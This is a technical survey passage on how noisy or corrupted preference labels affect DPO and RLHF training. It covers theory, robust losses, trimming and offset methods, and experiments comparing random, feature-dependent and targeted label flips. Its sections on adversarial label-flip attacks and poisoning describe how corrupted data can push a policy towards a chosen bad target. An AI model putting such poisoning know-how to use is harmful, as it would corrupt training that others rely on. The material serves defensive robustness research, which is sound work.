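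*Provably Robust DPO* is still a standard reference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the paper's loss as the treatment for noisy labels and suggests that an η between 5% and 20% covers most real annotation noise. But the correction depends on errors being spread evenly, which a developer can't determine from the total error rate.

### Accuracy and length

Suppose judges always choose the longer of two answers, and the longer answer is more accurate in 80% of pairs. In the rest, the shorter answer is more accurate, so the judges' error rate is 20%. The table compares two simple rules on these labels and on labels with the same error rate but randomly spread errors.

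| Where the 20% of errors fall | Labels that "prefer accuracy" matches | Labels that "prefer length" matches |
|---|---|---|
| At random over all pairs | 80% | 68% |
| On the pairs where the more accurate answer is shorter | 80% | 100% |

With random errors, "prefer length" matches four-fifths of the labels where length and accuracy agree (64% of all pairs) and one-fifth where they disagree (another 4%). Its total of 68% is clearly worse than the 80% that "prefer accuracy" matches. With errors concentrated on the pairs where length and accuracy disagree, "prefer length" matches every label.

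A reward model could have one weight for being more accurate and one for being longer. Given enough data with random errors, an uncorrected Bradley-Terry fit would set the accuracy weight to about 1.4 and the length weight to zero. With concentrated errors, the accuracy weight would level off near 0.7, while the length weight would keep growing for as long as training continued.

The corrected loss makes this worse by widening the gap in favour of "prefer length". Suppose each rule gives its preferred answer a 90% probability. On the concentrated errors, the ordinary loss is 0.105 for "prefer length" and 0.545 for "prefer accuracy", a difference of 0.44. With η set to 20%, the corrected losses are −0.627 and 0.105, a difference of 0.73. The formula subtracts the disagreement expected from chance, so a rule that never disagrees with the labels has an implied error rate of −33%. On pairs where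 all judges agree, the corrected loss also falls without limit as the score gap grows, whether or not the judges are right.

A negative error rate should make a careful developer suspicious. If exactly 20% of the labels are wrong, a rule that matches all of them must be wrong on 20% of pairs. "Prefer accuracy" disagrees with 20% of the labels, so its true error could be anything from zero to the 40% that the earlier 2ν bound allows, and it isn't necessarily the better rule.

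### Losses that need no noise rate

Some losses cope with uniform flips even if nobody knows the flip rate. Let z be the amount by which the model scores the recorded winner above the recorded loser. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always the same constant, K. The average loss under flips is then

(1 − η) · ℓ(z) + η · (K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2η) · ℓ(z) + ηK

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant. If each preference label is flipped with the same probability η, and η is below 1/2, then whatever minimises the expected symmetric loss on clean labels also minimises it on noisy ones. The function σ(−z) is a symmetric loss because σ(−z) + σ(z) = 1. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies reward learning with symmetric losses and shows that one part of ROPO's loss is symmetric.

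Liang and colleagues also try to remove wrong labels with ROPO, which alternates between training the model on the remaining records and dropping the share with the highest loss. They show that the ordinary DPO loss is unreliable for identifying wrong labels. With a flip rate of 30% and true preferences of 60%, the model's probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values before a clean record is sure to have a lower loss than a flipped one.

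Ordinary DPO also gives flipped records too much influence. The pull of a record on the model is σ(−z), which is strongest when the model disagrees most with the label. ROPO instead uses

4α/(1 + α)² · σ(−z) · (1 + α · σ(z))

where α is at least 1. If α is 6, the pull is strongest when the model mildly disagrees with the label and drops to about half of that when it strongly disagrees.

Neither idea helps with the concentrated errors. When score gaps are large, the loss σ(−z) counts disagreements with the labels, and the rule "prefer length" has none. A model that has learned this rule also has a low loss on every wrong label, so ROPO's filter would not single them out for removal. The theorems by Liang and colleagues assume random flips, as do most experiments in which developers test such losses.

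Stopping training early doesn't change the picture. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse DPO and related losses after a limited number of training steps. In their model, prompts form two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere, and each cluster has its own correct response. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error on new prompts stays near zero for flip rates up to

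1/2 − O((2 + γ)/γ · √(log N / N))

where N is the number of records and γ measures how tight the clusters are. With γ = 0.5 and the constant left out, the limit is about 8% for 1,000 records and 45% for 100,000. The early steps depend mainly on the difference between the average prompts with each label. Random flips shrink this difference but hardly change its direction. Their other noise model is a Bradley-Terry model with adjustable randomness, so neither of them ever makes the wrong answer the more frequent one. If judges misjudge one recognisable kind of prompt, the wrong labels all pull in the same direction and do not average out.

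### Corruption that can fall anywhere

Stronger guarantees hold no matter which records are wrong. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, let an adversary inspect a finished dataset and set the labels of up to a share ν of its records. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, let the adversary rewrite whole records. They seek policies for several agents, each with its own preferences. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, study a learner that chooses which options to compare, with a user who misjudges how good some options are.

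| Setting | What can be corrupted | What the data must cover | How the loss grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, fixed dataset | Labels, up to a share ν | Every direction | In proportion to ν |
| One policy, fixed dataset | Labels, up to a share ν | For RLHF, what one good policy does; for DPO, what every possible policy does | As √ν |
| Several agents, fixed dataset | Whole records, up to a share ν | Every direction | Nearly in proportion to ν |
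| Several agents, fixed dataset | Whole records, up to a share ν | One equilibrium and all departures from it by a single agent | As √ν |
| Learner chooses the comparisons | The user's perception of utility, by a total of C | No assumption, since the learner collects its own data | At least in proportion to C |

For the fixed datasets, the growth rates are upper limits. Each bound also has a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, but the part that depends on ν remains.

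The results in the first four rows assume that, before the adversary acts, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a reward that is linear in known features. Ordinary mistakes on close pairs therefore don't count towards ν. The results can also cover data that doesn't fit this model, because the misfit can be counted as corruption. If the model predicts that 90% of judges will choose an answer but only 80% do, an adversary who changes 10% of the labels could produce the same data. A developer can use the average difference between the predicted and actual shares as ν. In the accuracy-and-length example, if accuracy is worth a score gap of 3 on every pair, ν is about 23%.

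A direction here is a way in which the features of two compared answers can differ. The data cover a direction when the compared answers differ along it, and the coverage constant ξ is the average squared difference in the least covered direction. Zhou and colleagues prove that the loss is then at most of order ν/ξ. In the accuracy-and-length example, only the 20% of pairs where the two features disagree can show which one matters. If the features are scaled so that every difference has length 1, ξ is 20%. Judges misjudge exactly those pairs, so ν is also 20% and ν/ξ is 1, which is the most reward any policy could lose if the weights have a total length of 1.

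With more features, much less corruption is enough to make the bound useless. If all differences have length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/50 for 50 features. The bound also contains the factor 2 + e^B + e^(−B), where B is the largest allowed length of the list of weights. With 50 features, B = 1 and ν = 1%, the bound is at least 2.5 times an unspecified constant, while the loss can be at most 1. The theorem shows how the loss grows with ν, but a developer can't use it to determine whether 1% corruption is safe.

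Datasets rarely cover every direction. If the data cover only the directions that matter for one good policy, the guarantee weakens from ν to √ν. The adversary can pick records whose answers differ unusually strongly in some direction, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then bounds their combined effect only by √ν times the typical variation. At ν = 1%, √ν is 10%, and getting √ν down to 1% would require ν = 0.01%. Nika and colleagues note that the known lower bounds are linear in ν, so nobody has shown that poor coverage makes √ν unavoidable.

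Zhou and colleagues use a simple estimator for these results, which is ordinary logistic regression when there are no random flips to correct. A false label reverses the direction in which a record pulls the estimate, but it cannot make that pull arbitrarily strong, so the damage from each record is limited even without a special defence.

They also consider people who protect their privacy by reversing their own answers with a known probability η. The learner then applies the same kind of correction as Chowdhury and colleagues. If the adversary acts before these flips, the part of the bound due to corruption does not change, because the flips scale the effect of the false labels by 1 − 2η and the correction undoes this scaling. If the adversary acts afterwards, the flips do not weaken the false labels but the correction still magnifies them, so that part grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η),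 which is five at η = 40%. For random flips alone, their analysis improves the guarantee for the corrected loss on poorly covered data from n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/2). Under arbitrary corruption, the guarantee for the same loss includes an error that more data cannot remove.

With several agents, the goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Nika and colleagues measure the loss by adding up what each agent could still gain. Their bound for full coverage is slightly worse than linear in ν because it includes a factor that grows as ν shrinks, though more slowly than any power of 1/ν. Another factor is exponential in the number of steps and exceeds 22,000 for ten steps. The theorem requires ν to be at most a fifth of the coverage constant for rewards. Finding these equilibria is computationally intractable, so they give a faster algorithm for a looser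 kind of equilibrium, in which agents may coordinate their actions. Its loss also grows as √ν.

### When the learner chooses the comparisons

Cheng and colleagues work with dueling bandits. In each of T rounds, the learner shows a user two options and sees which one the user picks. Its regret counts how far both options fall short of the best one, so every bad suggestion has a cost. If the options have true utilities μ(a) and μ(b), the user picks a with probability

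σ(μ(a) − μ(b) + c)

where σ can be the logistic curve or a similar function, and c is the user's misperception in that round. The sizes of all these misperceptions add up to C. The learner doesn't know C, which is what Cheng and colleagues mean by "agnostic" corruption.

With the logistic curve, if two options differ in utility by 1, a misperception of 3.2 makes the user pick the worse one 90% of the time. No finite misperception can make the user pick it every time. In other work on dueling bandits, an adversary can reverse the user's choice directly, and each reversal counts as one unit of corruption.

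No learner can keep its regret below the order of d · max(√T, C), where d is the dimension of the options, T is the number of rounds and C is the total corruption over those rounds. Cheng and colleagues prove this even for a user who gets better with experience and a learner that knows how fast the user improves. If the misperception shrinks as 1/t^(1/4) over a million rounds, it ends at about 3% of its initial size, but the lower bound is still roughly 30 times higher than without corruption. If the user instead has the same misperception in a fixed share ν of rounds, C is proportional to νT, and the average regret per round is at least proportional to ν.

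The algorithm that Cheng and colleagues analyse compares the current option with a slightly different one and moves towards the new option if the user prefers it. By changing the step sizes, the learner can get a regret of order

√d · (T^(1−k) + T^k · C)

for any k above 0 and up to 1/4. For a million rounds, leaving out √d and constants, k = 1/4 gives about 32,000 without corruption and 348,000 with C = 10,000. The more cautious k = 1/10 gives 251,000 without corruption but only 291,000 with it. The learner has to decide in advance how much efficiency to give up for robustness. If the user misjudges a fixed share of rounds, C grows in proportion to T and the bound eventually exceeds the worst possible regret. The guarantee therefore helps only if mistakes become rarer over time.

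### Trimming, offsets and pessimism

Trimming discards suspicious records. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the weights w and the subset S of records that fit each other best:

maximise Σ_{i in S} log Pr_w(label i), where S contains a share 1 − ν of the records

Nika and colleagues use the same estimator for each agent, and the learner has to supply ν. With ν set to 20% in the accuracy-and-length example, "prefer accuracy" fits perfectly once the learner drops the 20% of labels that contradict it. "Prefer length" also fits perfectly, whichever 20% the learner drops, so the two tie. If the learner assumes any smaller ν, "prefer length" fits better.

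Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose Trim-K, a method that chooses which records to drop without looking at how well they fit. For policies whose scores are linear in known features, reversing a label changes a record's training gradient by βv, where v is the feature difference between the two answers. The size of this change doesn't depend on the label or the current policy, so Trim-K can compute it for every record before training. It then drops the K records where a false label could do the most damage. The user must supply K, an upper limit on the number of flips.

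Yang and colleagues prove that with Trim-K, the average gradient stays within an error of order K/N of the clean one for any K flips among N records. This guarantee is no better than the one without trimming, where K flips shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the K largest changes to individual records' gradients, divided by N. The bound for Trim-K contains that same sum plus further terms, because discarding good records also distorts the gradient. Trimming can still help if the dropped records resemble the rest, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that the theorem ranks the methods. Their target is what DPO would learn from the original labels, so the analysis treats any mistakes the judges made before the attack as correct.

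A different approach keeps all the records but gives each one its own offset. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, call their method R³M and model the probability of a recorded choice as

σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) + δ)

A large δ accounts for a surprising label without any change in the scores of the two answers. The fit adds a penalty of λ · |δ| for each record so that most offsets stay at zero. The best offset has a simple formula:

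δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − (r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), 0}

R³M's offsets limit the pull of any single record to λ. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the model scores the recorded winner 2 points below the loser. Without an offset, the pull would be 0.88. R³M sets the offset δ to about 1.15, which reduces the pull to 0.7. Users of R³M have to choose λ, but they don't need to know ν.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the rewards is at most of order (s + m)/n, where n is the number of records, s the number of corrupted ones and m the number of prompt-answer combinations. This bound goes to zero only if s grows more slowly than n. If a fixed share ν of the records is corrupted, it still allows an error of order √ν, as in the results for poor coverage. But the theorem sets the penalty so high that any nonzero offset raises the penalty by more than it lowers the loss. All offsets are therefore zero,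 and the theorem describes the ordinary fit.

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines corrected offsets with two other safeguards and bounds the reward that the policy loses. The bound grows with the square root of the average size of the true offsets. The penalties that the theorem allows again keep every estimated offset at zero, because an offset would become nonzero only if the model scored the rejected response above the preferred one by more than the largest possible score gap. So neither theorem shows that offsets reduce the damage from corrupted labels, although they may do so at the lower penalties that people use in practice.

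One of Chen and colleagues' two other safeguards is a penalty on length. When training the policy, they subtract a fixed amount from an answer's score for each token, the unit of text that a language model processes. This could correct the mistake in the accuracy-and-length example, but only because the developer already knows that the judges overvalue length.

Their other safeguard is a form of pessimism, which allows for uncertainty about the reward. In its standard form, the learner collects all the rewards that are plausible given the data into a confidence set W and chooses the policy π that does best in the worst case:

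maximise over π: min over r in W of [average r under π − average r under a reference policy]

The formula subtracts the reference policy's reward because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. If the data contain little information about some kind of answer, W includes reward functions that give it low scores, so the learner avoids relying on it. Under corruption, W must also be large enough to include the true reward despite the false labels, so the learner needs an upper limit on ν.

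*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains the policy against the worst-case preference probabilities near the observed ones, on the grounds that collecting more data is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty in the judges' preferences. If all judges choose the longer answer, the shorter answer could become the preferred one only if the method allowed those probabilities to move by more than 0.5.

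Pessimism can help even when the labels are not enough to determine which rule is right. If the learner allows for 20% corruption in the accuracy-and-length example, W contains both a reward for accuracy and a reward for length. Answers that are longer and more accurate score well on both, so the policy can safely produce more of them. When the more accurate answer is shorter, the two rewards conflict, and there is no reason to move away from the reference policy. If the learner allows for only 1% corruption, W contains no reward that puts accuracy first, and the learned policy favors the longer answer.

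## Controlled experiments: the same error rate placed differently

The proofs describe worst cases. To see how much wrong labels hurt ordinary training, researchers reverse a known share of the labels in a set of comparisons, train on the result and measure how much worse the trained system performs. If they reverse the same share in several patterns, they can also see how much the harm depends on where the errors fall.

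The share of labels an experimenter reverses equals the total error rate only if the original labels were all correct. Suppose 20% of a dataset's labels were already wrong and the experimenter reverses 30%. Reversing a wrong label makes it right, so reversing labels at random gives a true error rate of 38%. Choosing them another way could give anything from 10% to 50%. Some researchers avoid this problem by using a simulator or another model to supply the right answers, but the experiment then measures agreement with that simulator or model.

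### Random errors and close calls

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) tests three types of noise on two tasks. It measures the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that the trained model wins. Adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when more than 40% were wrong.

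*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives only the steeper figure, citing the earlier work as finding that 10% more flips can reduce performance by 30%. That is the top of the range, and it applies only when the labels are already close to coin tosses. The steeper drop at high flip rates fits the theory for random flips, where the number of comparisons needed grows ever faster as the flip rate approaches one half.

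Training still improved the models when 45% of the labels were wrong, and did harm only when the labels were completely random. At any given noise rate, the three types of noise did about the same damage, so Gao and colleagues conclude that performance depends on the rate of noise rather than its type. This is evidence against the idea that the placement of errors always matters, but they tested only three types.

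In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) concentrated the errors on close calls. They used six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning) and two Anthropic datasets, one about helpful answers and one about harmless ones. An existing reward model's scores served as the ground truth. A simulated judge chose the higher-scoring answer in each pair with probability σ(β · gap), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. Six values of β gave total error rates from 5% to 38%. In the noisiest setting, the judge was wrong about 27% of the time on pairs with a gap of 2, and almost half the time on near-ties.

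Across more than 12,000 runs, the researchers compared the Bradley-Terry model with a simpler method that ignores how the answers were paired. This method labels every chosen answer a winner and every rejected answer a loser, trains an ordinary classifier to tell them apart, and uses the classifier's output as the score. To test a learned reward model, the researchers generated 500 answers to each prompt, kept the one it scored highest, and scored that answer with the reward model that stood in for the truth.

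The Bradley-Terry model did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers lost less performance as errors increased. Surprisingly, the standard fit wasn't always the best way to use 40,000 noisy labels, even though the simulated judge followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

The experiment used the same reward model to produce the labels and the final scores, which is an obvious weakness. If that model overvalues long answers, a learned reward model that copies this fault gets full credit for it.

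Sun and colleagues also changed which pairs the judge saw. For each prompt they generated ten answers and had the judge compare either the two in the middle or the best and the worst. Reward models trained on only the middling pairs often failed to improve on the original language model. Randomly chosen pairs of answers to the same prompt had score gaps about as small, so the problem probably arises in practice too. With the middling answers, comparing across different prompts helped a great deal, because the score gaps were larger and the simulated judge made fewer mistakes. But while a reward model can score a poem and an answer about tax law on one scale, a person asked which is better might have no sensible reply.

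### Errors that depend on the pair

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) compared nine ways of placing errors at the same four rates, from 10% to 40%. They trained simulated robots from comparisons of short clips of movement. The simulator computes the true reward of each clip, so the right answer to each comparison is known.

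Their main learner was RIME, a 2024 method designed for random flips. RIME keeps labels that are close to the current reward model's prediction and filters out or reverses labels that are far from it. The table gives the average final return over five runs with 30% of the labels wrong, with the difference from random placement in brackets. Higher returns are better.

| Where the 30% of errors fall | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
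|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar clips, by raw distance | 517 (+154) | 381 (−93) | 214 (−99) |
| Similar clips, by a learned representation | 663 (+300) | 369 (−105) | 230 (−83) |
| Clips with different joint forces | 625 (+262) | 440 (−33) | 216 (−97) |
| Clips that the reward model scores almost equally | 498 (+136) | 182 (−292) | 195 (−118) |
| Raw distance and near-equal scores combined | 369 (+6) | 295 (−178) | 156 (−157) |
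| Learned representation and near-equal scores combined | 267 (−96) | 433 (−41) | 150 (−163) |
| Joint forces and near-equal scores combined | 338 (−25) | 403 (−71) | 130 (−183) |
| False labels closest to the reward model's predictions | 550 (+187) | 408 (−66) | 85 (−228) |

On HalfCheetah and Quadruped, random errors did the least damage of all nine patterns. On Walker, six of the other eight patterns hurt RIME less than random errors did. Some of the gaps were extreme at a 40% error rate. HalfCheetah's return dropped from 309 with random errors to 0.04 when the errors were on clips that were similar and had nearly equal scores. Walker's return rose from 120 with random errors to 360 when the errors were on similar clips.

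Li and colleagues emphasise that at a 10% error rate, non-random errors were harder than random ones in 20 of 24 cases (83%). The results were less one-sided at the other rates, with non-random errors harder in 11 of 24 cases at 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. Many of the individual differences could also be due to chance. At a 30% error rate, the five Walker runs with random errors had a standard deviation of 177, so a difference of 100 points means little. The loss of 292 points on HalfCheetah is much harder to attribute to chance.

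Some of the pattern has plausible explanations. Two similar clips usually have similar rewards, so ranking them wrongly does little harm. When the reward model scores two clips almost equally, it doesn't firmly predict which one is preferred, so RIME can't use its prediction to check the label. The errors also fall on different pairs as training proceeds, because the set of pairs with nearly equal scores changes as the reward model learns.

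That last pattern is a hard test for RIME but an odd model of a human judge, who can't know which pairs the reward model is unsure about. In the row that combines joint forces with near-equal scores, the weight on joint forces ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 depending on the task and the error rate, so the results don't describe a single fixed pattern.

RIME also had trouble beating methods with no defence against noise. Li and colleagues ran three of these, PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, on the same tasks. RIME failed to perform best in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. RUNE tended to be the most stable. SURF was often the worst, possibly because it generates extra labels with its own reward model and so multiplies the mistakes it has already learned.

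In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues used the errors that a vision-language model made when judging images. Three sizes of the model, Qwen 2.5 VL, compared images from two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a football into a goal with a robot arm. The researchers then trained again with random errors at the rate each model had produced. Higher returns are again better, which for the pole task means closer to zero.

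| Task and judge | Wrong labels | Return with the judge's own errors | Return with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, 7B model | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| Pole, 32B model | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Pole, 72B model | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Football, 7B model | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Football, 32B model | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Football, 72B model | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The most striking result is in the first row, where the smallest model was wrong on almost half of the pole pairs, but mostly when the two images looked alike. The robot still learned something useful, while random errors at the same rate made it fail completely. The results in the other rows are mixed, and the researchers ran the larger models only once, so small differences there are weak evidence. The robot did not learn the football task with any of the judges.

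Xu, Ye and colleagues ran their experiments on language models. They wrote a rule that gives each pair a flip probability based on the lengths of the answers, how predictable the text is to a language model, and how far apart the model scores the two answers. They then reversed the label of every pair whose probability exceeded 80%, adjusting the rule so that this covered 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. Although the rule uses probabilities, it produces a very pure form of agnostic noise, because the added error rate is 100% on the selected pairs and zero on the others.

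They used these labels to test FA-DPO, their variant of DPO. FA-DPO estimates the probability that each label has been reversed and can train towards the opposite answer if the estimate is above one half. The table gives results for Pythia-1B, a small language model, on HH Golden, a dataset in which good and bad answers are easy to tell apart. Accuracy is the share of unaltered test pairs that the model ranks correctly. The win rate is against the same model before preference training, as judged by another model, DeepSeek-V3. The first row is a simple calculation that assumes the test pairs resemble the training pairs.

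| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a rule that copies every reversal | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Accuracy, ordinary DPO | 98.9% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 73.3% | 58.6% |
| Accuracy, DPO corrected for random flips | 96.8% | 96.7% | 87.8% | 73.7% | 56.8% |
| Accuracy, FA-DPO | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Win rate, ordinary DPO | 87% | 34% | 30% | 21% | 27% |
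| Win rate, DPO corrected for random flips | 77% | 83% | 54% | 58% | 54% |
| Win rate, FA-DPO | 89% | 89% | 83% | 88% | 79% |

Ordinary DPO stayed within 4 points of the rule that copies every reversal, as we would expect if the model had learned which kinds of pairs the experimenters reversed and repeated the mistake on new ones. With random flips, there would be no pattern to learn. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for random flips helped at 10%, but at 40% it was slightly worse than no correction. The main experiments did not include random flips at these rates, so they can't show how much of the damage was due to placement.

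Reversing 10% of the labels cut ordinary DPO's win rate against its own starting model from 87% to 34%, even though its accuracy was still 93.5%. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, reversing 40% of the labels lowered ordinary DPO's accuracy to 52%, barely better than guessing, but its win rate was 64%, higher than the 56% it had with 20% reversed. The two measures may disagree partly because accuracy depends on the dataset's labels and the win rate depends on DeepSeek-V3's preferences.

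Ordinary DPO also lost accuracy with larger models. On UltraFeedback, raising the share of reversed labels from 20% to 40% lowered its accuracy from 74% to 65% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 71% to 62% for Mistral 7B. FA-DPO's accuracy stayed between 78% and 79% throughout.

Labels alone can't always distinguish two possible truths, so to recover the right answers, FA-DPO relies on the language model picking up the true pattern early in training, from the majority of labels that are still correct. In a warm-up phase, FA-DPO uses what the model has learned so far to estimate which labels are reversed. On HH Golden with 20% of labels reversed, its accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it. If the mistake were easier to learn than the truth, the model might learn the mistake first during the warm-up.

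The test also suits FA-DPO, because its estimator and the rule that reversed the labels were both logistic, and answer length strongly predicted the reversals. As a result, the estimated reversal probabilities had a correlation of 0.935 with the real ones, even though the estimator used only answer length in these experiments and the rule could use other features as well.

The length features are the average length of the two answers and the absolute difference between their lengths, which don't change if the answers swap places. A judge who always prefers the longer answer is wrong exactly when the better answer is shorter, but these features would be the same if the longer answer were the better one. So FA-DPO's success against length-related errors is little evidence that it would correct a preference for long answers.

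### Errors chosen to do harm

Yang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of placements for DPO. Their method, Trim-K, discards the records where a false label could do the most damage. They tested 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset derived from Reddit, and reversed 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs with the most influence on training, and on pairs an attacker chose to push the policy towards a particular bad target.

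The table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, over 100 candidate answers per prompt, between each trained policy and the policy that ordinary DPO learns from the original labels. Lower values are better.

| Method | No reversals | Random | Most influential pairs | Aimed at a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO corrected for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
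| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with a penalty on moving away from the starting policy | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO, designed for shifts in the data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

With ordinary DPO, the same number of wrong labels moved the policy about four times as far when they fell on influential pairs as when they were random, and seven times as far when they were aimed at a target. The correction for random flips made these differences much larger, because it cut the distance to a quarter when the flips were random but almost doubled it for influential pairs and nearly quadrupled it for targeted flips. A developer who knew only that exactly 30% of the labels were wrong could therefore greatly reduce or greatly increase the distance by applying the correction.

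Trim-K did well against errors on the most influential pairs because those are the pairs it discards. Its distance from the clean policy was 0.018, the same as when it discards 30% of a dataset with no reversed labels. Against the targeted flips, it discarded only 42% of the false records and ended up further from the clean policy than ordinary DPO. WDPO was almost unaffected by where the errors were placed, but even with no reversals its distance was 0.096, more than twice that of ordinary DPO with random flips. Its penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, which limits what it can learn from good labels as well as bad ones.

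These distances do not measure answer quality. Random flips shrink the gaps between scores without changing which answer is better, and the measure counts that loss of confidence as damage. It also treats the original Reddit-derived labels as correct, so it does not reward a defence for fixing mistakes already in them. The policy was much simpler than a chatbot, since it multiplied each answer's 384 features by fixed weights and added up the results. In a small test with a nonlinear policy and 30% targeted flips, the distances were 0.213 for ordinary DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty, so trimming alone again increased the distance.

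Yang and colleagues call the 30% rate a severe stress test and do not offer it as an estimate of real attacks. They also tried targeted flips at lower rates on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. With 30% of the labels reversed, adding the penalty to Trim-K brought the policy much closer to the clean one than ordinary DPO did. With 5% reversed, it left the policy at least twice as far from the clean one as ordinary DPO did, because the penalty did more damage than the false labels.

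## Measurements of human judgements: which noise model fits

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided where the errors fell. Finding out which noise model describes the mistakes human judges make on their own requires a kind of data that few preference datasets contain.

### The levelling-off test

As more judges vote on a pair, the majority settles on whichever item most of them favour, right or wrong. Over many pairs, the accuracy of majority votes therefore approaches

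1 − (share of pairs on which most judges are wrong)

Under bounded and Tsybakov noise there are no such pairs, so accuracy climbs to 100%. Under agnostic noise it can level off below that.

The table compares two populations in which a single judge is right 75% of the time. In the first, every pair has an error rate of 25%. In the second, the error rate is 12.5% on four-fifths of the pairs and 75% on the rest.

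| Judges per pair | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 25 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rate on every pair | 75% | 84% | 90% | 95% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Most judges wrong on a fifth of pairs | 75% | 80% | 81% | 81% | 80% | 80% |

With one judge per pair, the two populations look the same, and with three they differ by less than 5 percentage points. Most preference datasets have at most three judges per pair. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which compares synthetic speech, has three annotations for most pairs and 20 for each of 30 pairs, to check whether the majority vote of three judges holds in a larger panel. Twenty judges are enough to check whether a majority is stable, though a stable majority can still be wrong.

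Near-ties can make accuracy seem to level off as judges are added. If two items have a Bradley-Terry score gap of 0.1, the majority needs about 1,100 judges to be right 95% of the time, so accuracy with nine judges would look stuck even if the judges' errors were independent. Researchers therefore need to group the results by score gap, because errors on close calls should disappear as the gap grows, while shared errors may not. They also need to group them by kind of pair, since an average over all pairs can hide a small set of pairs that nearly everyone gets wrong.

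Identifying a single misjudged pair takes many votes. If 60% of people would pick the worse item, a panel of 20 will typically split 12 to 8. But if people were evenly divided, at least 12 of the 20 would pick that item a quarter of the time. With 100 judges, an even division would produce 60 or more votes for it less than 3% of the time.

### Attorneys and a known order

The test also needs right answers that do not come from the judges. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses three substitutes. The easiest is to check whether raters agree, but raters can agree because they all rely on the same surface cue. Outside facts, such as the solution to a maths problem, are better where they exist. In law, the outcome of a case is often misleading, since a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad. The third approach is to create better and worse answers on purpose.

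The researchers took that approach with 30 legal tasks. For each task, they used different prompts to get answers at three levels of quality from the language model Claude Opus 4.6. An attorney with more than 30 years of experience had reviewed several ways of creating such differences and considered this one realistic. Practising attorneys then made 1,530 comparisons.

The attorneys chose the better answer 66.9% of the time. But when Yang and colleagues combined the comparisons into a ranking for each task, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match. There were about 51 comparisons per task, or 17 for each pair of quality levels if they were evenly spread. If every comparison had an independent 33% chance of being wrong, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time. So the rankings are about as good as we would expect from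 random errors, and nothing suggests that most attorneys preferred the worse answer on many tasks.

This is the best evidence for bounded noise among these studies, but with only 30 tasks, the average could hide two or three on which most attorneys were wrong. If a prompt meant to produce a weak answer sometimes produced a good one, attorneys who disagreed with the intended order were right. The attorneys also knew the subject well, which removes one of the most likely causes of shared mistakes.

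### What agreement can and cannot show

Most studies have no known order and report only how often judges agree. If two judges independently have the same error rate η on a pair, they agree on it with probability

(1 − η)² + η² = 1 − 2η(1 − η)

The agreement rate is the same if we replace each judge's error rate η with 1 − η. Agreement of 80% could mean that each judge is wrong 11% of the time or 89% of the time, so we cannot distinguish bounded noise from agnostic noise by agreement alone.

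Judgements can be useful even when agreement is low. Attorneys with a 33% error rate on every pair would agree with each other only 56% of the time, but their pooled rankings could be nearly right.

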